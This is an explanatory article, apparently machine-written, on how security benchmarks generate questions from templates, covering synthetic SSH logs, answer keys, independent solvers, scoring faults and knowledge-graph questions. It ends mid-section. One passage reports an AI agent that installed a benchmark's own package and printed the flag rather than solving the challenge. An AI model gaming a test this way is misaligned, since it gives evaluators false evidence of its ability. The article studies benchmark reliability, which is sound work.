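# Template-generated questions in security benchmarks: how they are made, what they protect against and where they fall short

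## What is a template-generated security question, and why are they made?

A security benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to measure how well an AI system does security work, such as finding a break-in in the records of a computer network. In some benchmarks a person wrote every question. In others a program produces the questions: it takes a sentence with gaps, fills the gaps with new values and computes the right answer for each version. A short pattern of this kind might read:

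> Which source address made the most failed logins to HOST between START and END?

Two finished questions from the pattern could be:

> Which source address made the most failed logins to web-03 between 02:00 and 03:00? (Answer: 203.0.113.45)
>
> Which source address made the most failed logins to mail-01 between 14:00 and 14:30? (Answer: 198.51.100.7)

Each question comes with its own stretch of login records, which the AI system has to read or search. The task is realistic. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026), a study of how analysts search raw records, includes counting failed logins per source address among its example queries.

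A *template* is the pattern with its gaps, and *parameters* are the values that fill the gaps, here a machine name and two times. An *item* is one benchmark question with its data and correct answer. An item made from a template is an *instance* of that template. The *generator* is the program that chooses the parameters, makes the data and computes the correct answer, called the *answer key*. A scorer compares the model's response with the answer key.

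The records in the example are a *log*. The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets, with one entry per event. A failed login typically leaves an entry with a time, a user name and a source address. Security analysts read these entries, and many of them work in a *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems. When detection software raises an alert, an analyst decides whether it indicates a real attack and, if so, searches other logs to find out how far the intruder got.

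A *capture-the-flag* (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle from a competition. Players prove they have solved it by submitting the flag, a secret string hidden in the puzzle. Most CTF benchmarks concern breaking into systems, which differs from an analyst's job. CTFs are relevant here because competition organisers were early to give different players different versions of a puzzle, and they kept good records of what happened.

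*Training-data contamination* is the presence of test items, or of material that reveals them, in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to two students who both score 92% on an exam that one of them had already seen with the answers. The scores alone don't show which student that was. The paper distinguishes five types of contamination, and for all of them prior access counts only if it lets the system reach the score by some means other than the ability being tested. Knowing what login records look like is part of that ability, but knowing that the answer to the web-03 question is 203.0.113.45 is not.

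### Four ways to obtain items

The most obvious way to make security questions is for experts to write them. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, did this for AuditBench, a test of log investigation. They created 25 scenarios by carrying out attacks and ordinary activity on Windows and Linux virtual machines, noting when each step happened and collecting the logs. They took another 26 from the largest public dataset of system audit logs, but even there they found only four usable cases of an intruder securing lasting access and two of data theft. The benchmark has 51 scenarios in total, each with labels that people checked.

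Filling templates with a program produces more questions for the same labour. For *Dynamic Intelligence Assessment* (2024), Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues wrote 150 templates by hand, 100 of them in cybersecurity and computer science. One template produces an image with a key hidden inside it, and another produces a compiled program with a hidden key. Five instances of each template made a test of 750 questions. The generator can make more, but people still have to invent every template.

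Researchers can also give source material to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and have it write the questions. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, first had the model read all the details of an incident and draft questions with answers. The results were generic. Some questions had no definite answer, and some asked about security knowledge that was not in the logs. So the team built a graph that links each alert to the entities in it, such as user accounts, and gave the model a starting alert and a fixed entity elsewhere in the graph to serve as the answer. This produced 7,542 questions from eight simulated attacks. Gaddi, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *CyberMaskQA*, relied more on human review. They wrote 30 base scenarios, had a model expand them to 260 questions, and checked every question by hand, correcting some and discarding ten. The faults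 included questions with several plausible answers and questions whose correct option was noticeably longer than the wrong ones. They then expanded the set to 2,000.

Live competitions supply challenges that nobody has published yet. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents (models that can run tools and act over many steps) in five live CTF competitions. All the agents shared one team account, and an intermediary program passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so that the experiment barely disturbed the human contest. However, the challenges stop being new once players post their solutions afterwards, and researchers can't choose what a competition covers.

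Many benchmarks mix these methods. *MITRE-SAGE* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) presents MITRE-QA, a set of 3,000 questions that draws mainly on public catalogues of attack techniques, software weaknesses and vulnerabilities. A Python program produced 1,750 of the questions, covering five of the eight tasks, by filling in templates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote another 500 from documents, and the last 750 came from an existing question set and a public library of detection rules. GPT-4.1 also wrote the answers to the 1,000 template questions that call for a written response, using supporting documents, and people marked the correct options for the multiple-choice template questions. Two of the researchers then checked every question-answer pair.

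*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) divides the work the other way round. A deterministic program simulates a company for 51 days, sets every fact and writes the answer key, while language models write only the prose of messages and documents. The word "template" therefore describes only how a question was worded. How far to trust a benchmark's score also depends on where its logs and answer key came from.

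### Reasons for generating items

Writing questions by hand is expensive. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for one professionally written exam question. It also cites an estimate that a 40-question computerised exam given twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which would cost $3 million to $5 million. These figures are for educational and licensing exams, but security researchers report the same problem. *AutoCTF* (Hulin, Davis and colleagues) describes each capture-the-flag (CTF) competition as bespoke, with challenges that experts craft at considerable cost, and presents a system that automatically inserts exploitable bugs into programs.

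Having few questions also makes scores coarse. In the part of AuditBench that Anand and colleagues recorded themselves, each task has five attack scenarios, so one missed attack lowers a model's detection rate on that task by 20 percentage points. A template can generate many more questions, but a thousand instances of the failed-login template give a precise score for only one narrow skill.

For logs, a computable answer is probably the better reason to use templates. Finding the true answer in real logs takes work, even for a simple question like the one about failed logins. The SSH remote-login records that Luo and colleagues used contain 98 message formats, and a failed login can appear in several of them. One line begins "Failed password" and another "authentication failure". A program that misses one of these formats returns a wrong count without an error message. Luo and colleagues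 wrote a parser for each type of log and a small procedure for each of their 133 questions, then checked samples against the raw lines by eye. Some questions, such as "return all network errors", had no sharp boundary, so the researchers had to sort the lines into definite matches, borderline matches and non-matches.

A generator that writes the log itself avoids most of this, because it sets the number of failed logins for each address before writing any lines. Flynt makes a related argument against letting language models invent the records freely. A model might date an incident to 3 a.m. in a chat thread and to 9 a.m. in the matching support ticket, and without an independent record of the facts nobody could tell which was right. OrgForge-IT derives both documents from the same simulated event. This approach guarantees that the log and the answer key agree, but it does not make the log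 resemble a real one, and a mistake in the generator's logic will recur in every instance it affects.

Generation also gives the designer some control over difficulty. In the failed-login template, the designer could lengthen the log or narrow the gap between the two busiest addresses. Wu and colleagues measure a question's difficulty by the length of the shortest path through the graph from the starting alert to the answer. For one of their tasks, Habibzadeh and colleagues set the mix in advance, with 70% of questions requiring one step between linked catalogue entries, 20% requiring two and 10% requiring three. Flynt spreads one simulated data theft over three consecutive days, so a system that examines each day separately cannot see all of it. These are designers' assumptions about what makes a question hard, and they need checking against results.

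Templates also help when answers leak. Once a benchmark is public, so are its answers. In one test by Lee and colleagues, an agent with web access installed the benchmark's own software package and printed the flag from it. With a generator, the maintainers can replace an exposed instance with one that has a different answer. Whether that is enough depends on what leaked, and Angulo and colleagues list regeneration as a remedy for only one of their five types of contamination.

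The last reason is confidentiality. Real logs contain network addresses, host names and user accounts, and Gaddi and colleagues point out that sending such data to a cloud-based model is often unsafe, or not feasible at all in regulated settings. Publishing it in a benchmark would expose it to everyone. Wu and colleagues avoided this by running their attacks against "Alpine Ski House", a fictional company used to demonstrate security products, and Flynt's employees are also fictional.

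### Origins in exams and hacking competitions

The method comes from educational testing, where it is called automatic item generation. Gierl and Lai credit the idea to a 1969 work by Bormuth and describe a three-step version. Specialists write a template, called an "item model", then specify the content that may go into it, and a program assembles the combinations. Their example is a question from a medical licensing exam about a patient with a hernia. The template has slots for the patient's age and sex, the location of the lump, the pain, the onset, the physical findings and the blood result, and it produced 256 questions. That figure fits eight ages, two sexes, four locations and four types of hernia, with the remaining details tied to the type. Without such constraints, the program would also have produced questions about patients whose symptoms made no medical sense. A second template,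 which also varied the sentence structure and the final question, produced 16,384 questions.

Gierl and Lai report that many test developers called questions made from simple templates "clones" or "Franken-items" because they looked so alike. They also warn that someone still has to measure how difficult the generated questions are, and that the usual method, a trial on real candidates, is often not feasible for thousands of questions. Large-scale testing still uses the approach, as *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* (2025) shows for mathematics.

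An early large-scale trial of template-generated security questions took place at picoCTF, an online competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for school students. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, by Burket, Chapman and colleagues, describes the 2014 edition, in which 3,185 eligible teams competed over 12 days. Ten of the 66 challenges came from templates, with 100 instances each. In one of the easier templated challenges, the server attached a new flag to a fixed message and encrypted the result by shifting every letter a random number of places along the alphabet. Teams received their instances at random, so a team that submitted the flag from an instance it hadn't been given had very probably copied it.

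Of the 127,412 flags that teams submitted to these ten challenges, 1,081 (0.84%) were of this sort, and they came from 460 teams. The count is approximate because it misses copying between teams that happened to have the same instance, and it includes flags that some students had found themselves and reused after joining a second team. The different versions also helped the organisers trace leaks. When a player posted video solutions on YouTube five days into the contest, wrong submissions of one flag rose sharply, and because few teams had that flag, the organisers could usually work out whom to contact.

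The trial exposed two weaknesses that carry over to AI benchmarks. First, instances of one template can accidentally differ in difficulty. In a decryption challenge, one of the 100 instances had a key of zero, which left the message unencrypted, so the teams that received it only had to copy the flag. Second, and more basically, Burket and colleagues note that templates don't stop teams from sharing the *method* for a challenge, since the underlying problem stays the same.

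*Capture the Flags* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites the code of existing challenges to produce families of instances that look different but can be solved with the same attack. An agent can't reuse a memorised flag if the new instance has a different one, but it may still solve the whole family if it has memorised the attack.

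## How is a question built from a template?

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) contains a very short template adapted from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. An observer sees a shark with several remoras (small fish that cling to larger animals) attached, and the solver has to work out the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the shark's. The program picks one of ten names for the observer and may replace the shark with a whale or a dolphin. It picks a ratio from 4, 5, 10, 20 and 25, derives an animal length that fits rather than drawing one at random, and stores 100 divided by the ratio as the answer. Every answer is therefore a whole number, but only five answers are possible, however many names and lengths the program combines.

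A log question also needs a log, and most of the work goes into making the log. The failed-login question, with a second part added, illustrates the full process: which address made the most failed logins on a host in a time window, and did any attempt succeed?

### From a skill to a pattern

The designer first chooses a skill to test. Luo and colleagues sort log questions into four classes by the operations they require. The simplest require only selecting lines, such as all failed logins. Others require extracting a field from those lines, counting the lines in groups, or joining lines, for instance to find users who logged in from two addresses within 60 seconds. The first half of the failed-login question is a counting question, and the second half adds a lookup for one address. Neither half tests whether a model can tell an attack from a user who has forgotten a password.

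Next comes the wording. "Did any attempt succeed?" could mean any attempt from the top address or any attempt at all. On a busy server staff log in every hour, so under the second reading the answer is nearly always yes. A safer pattern is:

> Which source address made the most failed SSH logins to HOST from START up to but not including END, and did any login from that address succeed in the same period?

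Precise wording often makes a question clumsy. In several questions, Luo and colleagues tell the solver to leave out port scans and dropped connections in which nobody tried to log in. In another, they specify the year 2000 because timestamps in this kind of log usually omit the year.

### Parameters and the number of possible questions

The designer then sets the range of each parameter:

| Parameter | Allowed values | Number |
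|---|---|---|
| Host | Machine names such as web-03 | 40 |
| Top address | 203.0.113.1 to 203.0.113.254 | 254 |
| Time window | One-hour periods in a day | 24 |
| Failed logins from the top address | 20 to 200 | 181 |
| Outcome | A login succeeded, or none did | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 88,270,080 distinct questions, or instances. With their benchmark, DIA-Bench, Tihanyi and colleagues introduced the notation *d(t)* for the number of distinct instances a template *t* can produce. A test that draws *k* instances from each of *n* templates has *n* × *k* items.

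With a *d(t)* this large, a program can choose parameters at random. If it draws five instances, the chance that any two are identical is about one in nine million. But if a template has only ten possible instances, five random draws would contain a duplicate about 70% of the time. For such templates, Tihanyi and colleagues vary the parameters systematically, which they call "Local Task Fuzzing", so that the program never uses the same combination twice. They require *k* to be smaller than *d(t)*.

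Systematic variation can help even when duplicates are no concern. Five random instances of the failed-login template will all have the same outcome one time in 16. A model that always gives the matching answer, "yes" or "no", would then get the second half of every question right. A designer can avoid this by fixing the mix of outcomes in advance.

A large *d(t)* doesn't make the questions varied, though. The same short procedure answers all 88 million: keep the lines for the right host and hour, count the failures from each address, pick the address with the most, and look for a successful login from it.

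### Writing the log and the answer key

Real SSH servers already write their logs from templates. As Luo and colleagues explain, the server's code contains a fixed message with slots for the login method, user, address and port, and it fills the slots whenever somebody logs in. A generator can copy these messages and fill the slots itself. In outline:

```
host    = random choice from 40 hosts
top     = random choice from 254 addresses
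start   = random choice from 24 hours
fails   = random whole number from 20 to 200
success = random choice of yes or no

write `fails` failed logins from top to host, in the first 55 minutes
if success is yes:
    write one accepted login from top to host, in the last 5 minutes

for each of 5 rivals (other addresses from the same 254):
    write 0 to (fails - 1) failed logins to host, inside the hour
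for one of the rivals:
    write (fails + 10) to (fails + 50) failed logins to host,
    outside the hour

write accepted logins by staff, from office addresses
write failed logins to other hosts

sort all lines by time
answer key = (top, success)
```

Suppose the program draws web-03, 203.0.113.45, 02:00, 34 failures and a success. A few lines of the log might be:

```
Mar 14 02:03:11 web-03 sshd[4121]: Failed password for root from 203.0.113.45 port 50122 ssh2
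Mar 14 02:03:14 web-03 sshd[4123]: Failed password for backup from 203.0.113.45 port 50130 ssh2
Mar 14 02:17:40 web-03 sshd[4188]: Failed password for root from 203.0.113.88 port 41877 ssh2
Mar 14 02:31:05 web-03 sshd[4240]: Accepted publickey for mlee from 192.0.2.18 port 59271 ssh2
Mar 14 02:57:26 web-03 sshd[4302]: Accepted password for backup from 203.0.113.45 port 50391 ssh2
Mar 14 03:04:52 web-03 sshd[4377]: Failed password for root from 203.0.113.88 port 42010 ssh2
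```

The generator stores "203.0.113.45, yes" as the answer key.

The other lines are chosen so that a model that ignores a condition in the question can get the wrong answer. For example, if 203.0.113.88 fails to log in 31 times inside the hour and 60 times after it, a model that ignores the end of the window will count 91 failures and name the wrong address. The lines also include successful staff logins, so in instances where the top address never gets in, a model that treats any successful login as the attacker's will answer wrongly. The rival addresses come from the same range of 254 as the top address. If they came from a different range, a model could identify the attacker from the first digits alone. That would be a shortcut, meaning a regularity that gives away the answer without the skill being tested.

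### How the answer key can go wrong

Limiting each rival to `fails - 1` failures prevents a tie with the top address. If the limit were `fails`, 203.0.113.88 would also fail 34 times in some instances. The log would then contain two correct addresses but the key only one, so a model that answered 203.0.113.88, or pointed out the tie, would lose the mark. With five rivals, each equally likely to get any number of failures from zero up to that limit, about 6% of instances would have a tie. The rate would be 22% when the top address fails 20 times and 2.5% when it fails 200 times.

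Double entries are harder to spot. A failed login can leave one line from the SSH server ("Failed password") and another ("authentication failure") from PAM, the Linux component that handles authentication. If the generator wrote both lines for each of the rival's 31 failures but only one for each of the top address's 34, counting lines would put the rival ahead by 62 to 34, even though it had fewer failed attempts. The designer has to decide whether to count lines or attempts and make that clear in the question.

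A question can fairly include mixed log formats if its answer key is correct, because real logs have them. When Luo and colleagues gave a model a single sample log line and asked about failed logins to the root account, the model wrote code that matched the server's message but missed PAM's, and scored zero.

*RePro* (2026) sorts generator faults by type, with examples from VarBench, which uses a language model to turn existing benchmark questions into templates with code that computes the answers. Some of these programs don't run, which is the least harmful fault because somebody will notice it. Others run but return a wrong answer or produce a question that breaks an unwritten condition. For example, the failed-login question assumes a single top address, and only the limit on the rival addresses prevents a tie.

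A similar oversight affected a much larger claim about AI in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested models on generated puzzles. In one puzzle, pairs of characters have to cross a river in a small boat. The researchers made it harder by adding pairs but kept the boat's capacity at three. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with that boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The scoring program therefore gave models zero for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeats the experiment with only solvable puzzles.

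The original researchers responded by limiting their analysis to puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argued that their conclusion still held because most models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. If so, the fault made some items invalid but did not change the result. A program that searched for solutions would still have found the fault before any model attempted the puzzle.

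### Checking the generator

For the failed-login template, an independent solver can be very short:

```
keep the lines where the host matches and START <= time < END
count failed logins per address
if two addresses share the highest count: reject the instance
answer = (top address, whether it has an accepted login)
if answer differs from the key: reject the instance and investigate
```

The solver should work only from the finished question and log, without the generator's parameters. Ideally, someone other than the generator's author writes the solver, since one person may make the same mistake in both programs, such as about where the hour ends.

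When two programs give different answers to a question, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Luo and colleagues wrote quick scripts to imitate an analyst in a hurry, and one returned 5,747 rows where the checked answer key had 93. The script had wrongly counted a type of session message. Only a person reading the log could establish that the key was right.

People also read samples of the finished questions. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turned GSM8K questions into templates, the researchers first confirmed that the original numbers satisfied each template's conditions and gave the original answer. They then read ten random instances of each template. After testing the models, they reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Reading ten instances works well for finding a fault that affects every instance, but it would miss the 6% tie problem more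 than half the time. Checking the models' answers can also miss faults, because two models can make the same mistake as the answer key.

The checks in *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark with 150 engineering templates, go further. The team ran each template with 500 random seeds and had a program verify the printed arithmetic. Three language models then reviewed the code and some instances, and the team revised the templates the models flagged. Finally, three experts in each branch of engineering solved one instance of every template in their branch by hand before seeing the stored solution. The team had mixed four deliberately faulty items into each branch's set, and every expert rejected all four.

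Of the 504 hand solutions that gave a number comparable with the answer key, 459 were within 1% of it. Three experts each solving 150 templates would produce only 450 solutions, so the 504 probably include solutions for the planted faults, which would explain some of the 45 mismatches.

When language models write questions freely, the flaws can be scattered, each with a different cause. A fault in a template recurs across questions, so it does more damage if nobody notices it, but one correction fixes it. *BenchBench* (2026) describes a collection of 16,669 freely written questions, of which 14,893 remained after automatic filtering. Two people rated 146 questions from a sample, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%).

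A valid question can still be useless if every model gets it right. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a system for generating safety, security and privacy tests, therefore also calibrates difficulty. Most candidate questions must be on topic, have an answer that an outside source supports, and pass a quality review by a language model. A panel of small models then attempts them, and the system uses the results to steer the next round towards questions that only some models get right.

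For the privacy questions, Deniz and colleagues instead use templates, with a program that inserts invented personal details into legal and medical documents whose sensitive fields are already labeled. They don't adjust these questions from round to round, because rewriting the documents could change which details count as a leak. The same selection by difficulty could be applied to the failed-login template, but the score would then describe only the selected instances, not the template as a whole.

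### Six criteria for a benchmark that changes

A survey by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, proposes six criteria for judging benchmarks that produce new questions. They can be applied to a single template too:

| Criterion | What it measures | The failed-login template |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Average agreement between the stored answers and the true ones | High if the constraints hold; ties would lower it |
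| Scalability | How many questions the method produces for its cost, relative to the size of the original set | High: new instances cost almost nothing once the generator works |
| Collision | The share of questions that two separately generated sets have in common, and the number of sets needed to reproduce an earlier one | Exact repeats are very rare |
| Stability of complexity | How much difficulty varies from one generated set to the next (its variance) | Stable for large sets, less so for small ones |
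| Diversity | How far new questions differ from the originals and from each other | Low: only the values change |
| Interpretability | How easily people can follow the way a question came about | High: the generator is short |

Correctness is the hardest of these to measure directly. Chen and colleagues define it using an "oracle" that always returns the true answer. In practice, an independent solver or an expert has to replace the oracle. They also acknowledge that no measure of complexity works across all fields.

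Their definition of stability also has a gap because it compares whole sets. Two sets of 1,000 failed-login questions could have the same average difficulty while each contains some trivial instances and some very long ones. *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) addresses the related problem of separating templates that a model reliably fails from those where it was unlucky once or twice. It searches a benchmark's templates, uses more of the testing budget on those that look hard, and certifies a template as hard only when the lower confidence bound on the model's error rate passes a set threshold.

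Chen and colleagues suggest measuring diversity with scores based on shared words and phrases. A designer could easily inflate such a score by wording the failed-login question in ten different ways, without testing any new skill.

Some of the criteria also conflict, and the survey lists balancing correctness and scalability as an open problem. It gives GSM-Symbolic no credit for scalability, presumably because people have to write and check every template. It gives no credit for interpretability to any of the seven benchmarks it lists as relying on language models to make the questions. None of the six criteria covers whether the questions test anything an analyst needs to do, so a generator could do well on all of them and still produce millions of correct questions about an unimportant skill.

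### How scoring can spoil a correct question

A scorer can mark a right answer wrong even when the question, log and key are all correct. For example, a model might reply to the web-03 question, "203.0.113.88 came close with 31 failures, but 203.0.113.45 had 34 and then got in." A scorer that takes the first address in the response, or one that looks for the word "yes", will mark this wrong. A scorer that accepts any response containing the right address will mark it right, but will also pass a model that lists every address in the log.

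*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists grading faults, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys as reasons to call an item invalid. Its example of a grading fault is a scorer that expects "4" and rejects "4.00". Sometimes strict grading is deliberate. Tihanyi and colleagues let models skip a question by replying with a set phrase. OpenAI's o1-mini tried to skip 52 questions but got the format wrong, and Tihanyi and colleagues marked all 52 as incorrect because they considered failing to follow the format a limitation of the model. This is defensible, but the score then mixes the ability to solve problems with the ability to follow formatting instructions.

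In log analysis, *When the Ruler is Broken* (Garware and Zisad, 2026) shows how much a scoring script can affect measured accuracy. Garware and Zisad had trained a small language model on 450 labelled log entries to name the type of threat and its severity, and had reported 68% accuracy on threat types. When they retrained the model and applied the same kind of scoring script to 50 test entries, accuracy on threat types was 0%. The script searched for the label "THREAT_TYPE", but the model had written "Threat Type", so the script counted every answer as wrong and produced no error message. A more tolerant script gave 76% on the same 50 responses. Accuracy on severity was 58% under both scripts, because the model's "Severity" differed from the expected label only in capitalisation, which the strict script ignored.

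Garware and Zisad attribute the whole gap to the label, but their tolerant script also mapped detailed answers onto 13 broad categories, so a specific variety of SQL injection (an attack that slips commands into a database query) counted as "SQL injection". The label explains the zero, but some of the 76% may come from the broader categories. They also didn't measure how often the tolerant script accepts a wrong answer.

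The 12 remaining errors were all in reconnaissance, brute force and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords), three categories with four entries each. All three can appear in a log as rapid, repeated requests, and Garware and Zisad note that even human analysts often need more than one entry to tell them apart. Some of these items may therefore have no clear answer.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, looked for such faults much more widely. They ran ten models on eight security benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They examined every stage that affects a score: the dataset, the prompt, the model settings, the extraction and scoring of answers, and how the benchmark combines results. Where they could, they changed one setting and held the rest fixed. They tested scoring rules on stored responses, so any difference in scores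 had to come from the rule. Changes to prompts or model settings required new responses.

They found 15 recurring faults. Three of the largest effects were:

| Benchmark and model | Cause | Two scores for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | The benchmark limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), below the hosting service's minimum, so every request failed | 0.3% and, with a limit of 16, 81.4% |
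| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | One rule required the whole response to match the key, another only its beginning | 0.3% and 80.0% |
| CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | One rule left unreadable answers out of the total, another counted them as wrong | 100.0% and 0.2% |

In the CTI-Bench case, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. That is 0.2% of all questions or 100% of readable answers, and neither figure is a good estimate of its ability. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standard settings and a scorer that could read varied formats, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

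These are extreme cases. Different extraction rules changed the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median change was only 1.3 percentage points. Rankings were less stable, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark under standard settings. The standard settings also involve choices, including the use of a language model as judge, although a second judge agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts.

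The audit also found wrong answer keys. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions where most models' answers differed from the key, and an automated check of 998 of them against outside sources confirmed 238 errors (24%). The error rate for the benchmarks as a whole can't be inferred from this figure, because the questions were selected for having doubtful keys.

Most of these benchmarks use fixed questions, but a scoring fault could be more misleading with templates. If a model phrases its answer to the failed-login question in a way the scorer can't parse, it will probably do so in every instance. It would then fail all *k* versions, just as it would if it lacked the skill. As a safeguard, Garware and Zisad propose that researchers report, for any category with accuracy below 50%, whether the failures were wrong answers, empty responses or answers that the scorer couldn't extract.

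## How are questions drawn from knowledge bases and incident logs?

The failed-login generator generates its own facts, while other security benchmarks build questions from existing ones. MITRE-QA, by Habibzadeh and colleagues, uses public catalogues of vulnerabilities and attacks. ExCyTIn-Bench, by Wu and colleagues, uses the logs of eight attacks that the team staged in a fictional company's cloud systems. For *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a platform that can repeat 29 attacks and record fresh logs each time. For *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the questions from malware and threat reports.

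Rules, language models and people divide the work differently in each benchmark:

| Benchmark | What rules decide | What a language model writes | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE-QA | The wording of 1,750 questions and the catalogue entries in them | Another 500 questions, and the answers to 1,000 of the template questions | Mark the correct options in multiple-choice template questions and check every question-answer pair |
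| ExCyTIn-Bench | Which alerts a question connects, and which name, address or identifier is the answer | The wording of each question, and a worked solution | Stage the attacks |
| SecLog-Bench | How to combine log lines from different sources, and a first label for each extract | A draft explanation of each label | Confirm or revise every label and explanation |
| CyberSOCEval | Very little | Questions, options and answers, plus a second pass that rejects faulty ones | Check and edit every question |

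The division of work between rules and the language model matters most for the answer key. ExCyTIn-Bench uses a rule to pick the answer before the model writes anything. In CyberSOCEval, the model proposes the question and answer together, so the accuracy of the key depends on the checks that follow.

### Filling slots from a catalogue

MITRE-QA draws mainly on four public catalogues. Each CVE entry covers one flaw in a specific product, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details. CWE lists general types of weakness, CAPEC lists patterns of attack that exploit them, and ATT&CK describes the techniques of known hacking groups and malware. The entries refer to one another. For example, a CVE entry usually identifies the CWE weakness behind the flaw. Together, the entries form a *knowledge graph*, a network whose points (*entities*) are the entries and whose lines (*relations*)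 are the references between them.

Habibzadeh and colleagues' program fills the slots of each template with entities, their attributes and their relations. A simple template of this kind might read:

> Which type of weakness is behind VULNERABILITY?

If the program picks CVE-2023-34362, a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit Transfer, the answer is CWE-89, SQL injection. A longer template could ask for an attack pattern that exploits the weakness behind the same flaw, which adds a step from CWE-89 to CAPEC. Longer paths make it harder to keep the answer unique. CAPEC links several attack patterns to CWE-89, including ordinary and "blind" SQL injection, so only one of them can appear among the options.

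The table lists the benchmark's eight tasks, six of which Habibzadeh and colleagues designed. It also gives the scores of MITRE-SAGE, their question-answering system, next to the best score of any other system they tested. Scores run from 0 to 1. For multiple-choice tasks (MC) they are the share of correct answers, and for written tasks (W) a measure of "answer correctness".

| Task | Items | Source of questions | Mix of content | MITRE-SAGE | Best other system |
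|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept (W) | 500 | Existing question set | General security concepts | 0.472 | 0.577 |
| Describe an entry (W) | 500 | Templates | 70% CVE, 10% CWE, 10% CAPEC, 10% other | 0.532 | 0.353 |
| Follow relations between entries (MC) | 500 | Templates | 70% one relation, 20% two, 10% three | 0.890 | 0.310 |
| Identify an entry from a description (MC) | 500 | GPT-4.1 | 70% CVE, 10% CWE, 10% CAPEC, 10% other | 0.852 | 0.947 |
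| Describe an entry through its relations (W) | 250 | Templates | Equal shares of all entity types | 0.488 | 0.162 |
| Profile a hacking group or malware (W) | 250 | Templates | Groups and malware only | 0.511 | 0.156 |
| Identify an entry from its relations (MC) | 250 | Templates | CVE, CWE and CAPEC only | 0.724 | 0.384 |
| Match a detection rule to a technique (MC) | 250 | Public library of rules | Detection rules | 0.652 | 0.860 |

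The paper's difficulty labels depend on the design of MITRE-SAGE, in which a coordinating model sends requests to several helper models. Habibzadeh and colleagues call a task "single-hop" if one request to one helper is enough. A single database query can follow three relations, so they class even the three-relation questions in the third row as single-hop. The label might greatly understate how hard those questions are for a system with a different design.

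Habibzadeh and colleagues generated the questions from templates but had people mark the correct options. For questions that follow relations in the graph, a program could have looked up the answers.

The correctness score for the written tasks is 75% factual agreement with the reference answer, as judged by a language model, and 25% similarity of meaning. A wrong answer on the right topic therefore earns some credit. When profiling groups and malware, GPT-4.1 scored 0.156 for correctness and 0.543 for similarity. Similarity accounts for 0.136 of that correctness score, so the factual score was about 0.03 out of 1. The same calculation gives MITRE-SAGE a factual score of about 0.42.

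### When the tested system can look up the answers

MITRE-SAGE retrieves information from the same MITRE and NVD catalogues that supplied the questions. One helper queries a knowledge graph that Habibzadeh and colleagues built from the catalogues, another searches the text of the entries, and a third searches the web. MITRE-SAGE could therefore look up the source material, while GPT-4.1, the model it was compared with, answered without retrieval. GPT-4.1 may still have seen these public catalogues in training.

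MITRE-SAGE came first in the five tasks whose questions came from templates and in none of the other three. Access to the graph probably explains much of this pattern. Habibzadeh and colleagues also tested a simpler retrieval system that could search the text of the entries but had no graph. It had the best score, 0.947, at identifying an entry from its description, which requires the text, but scored only 0.228 at following relations, which requires the graph.

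This is a reasonable test for an organisation choosing a reference tool for its analysts, because the tool would also have the catalogues in practice. It is weaker evidence that MITRE-SAGE reasons better about security. The two tasks with questions from outside these catalogues are more informative about its reasoning, and MITRE-SAGE did worse on both. GPT-4.1 matched 86% of detection rules to the right technique, compared with 65% for MITRE-SAGE.

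### From alerts to a graph

The answer to a catalogue question is in a known place, but an investigation usually starts with one alert, and the analyst has to work out where to look next. Wu and colleagues built ExCyTIn-Bench to test whether AI agents can do this. They modelled eight attacks on documented ones, including a 2021 ransomware campaign, and collected logs of sign-ins, emails, processes, network traffic and other activity. The logs fill 57 tables, some with more than 100 columns. The agent sees none of them in advance and has up to 25 turns to query the database and find the answer.

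When a language model wrote questions freely from the incident details, the questions were generic and tended to ignore the connections between alerts, events and entities. Wu and colleagues then looked at how analysts review incidents. An analyst takes an alert, picks out something it mentions, such as a user account, searches for other events with the same account, and repeats the process with what they find.

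The alert records already contain these connections, because each one lists the accounts, machines, addresses, files and processes involved. Wu and colleagues turned each incident into a *bipartite graph*, meaning a graph with two kinds of points in which every line joins one kind to the other. Here the two kinds are alerts and entities, and a line means that the alert's record mentions the entity. Two alerts connect if they share an entity. For example:

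```
sign-in alert -- user ID -- inbox-rule alert -- account SID
```

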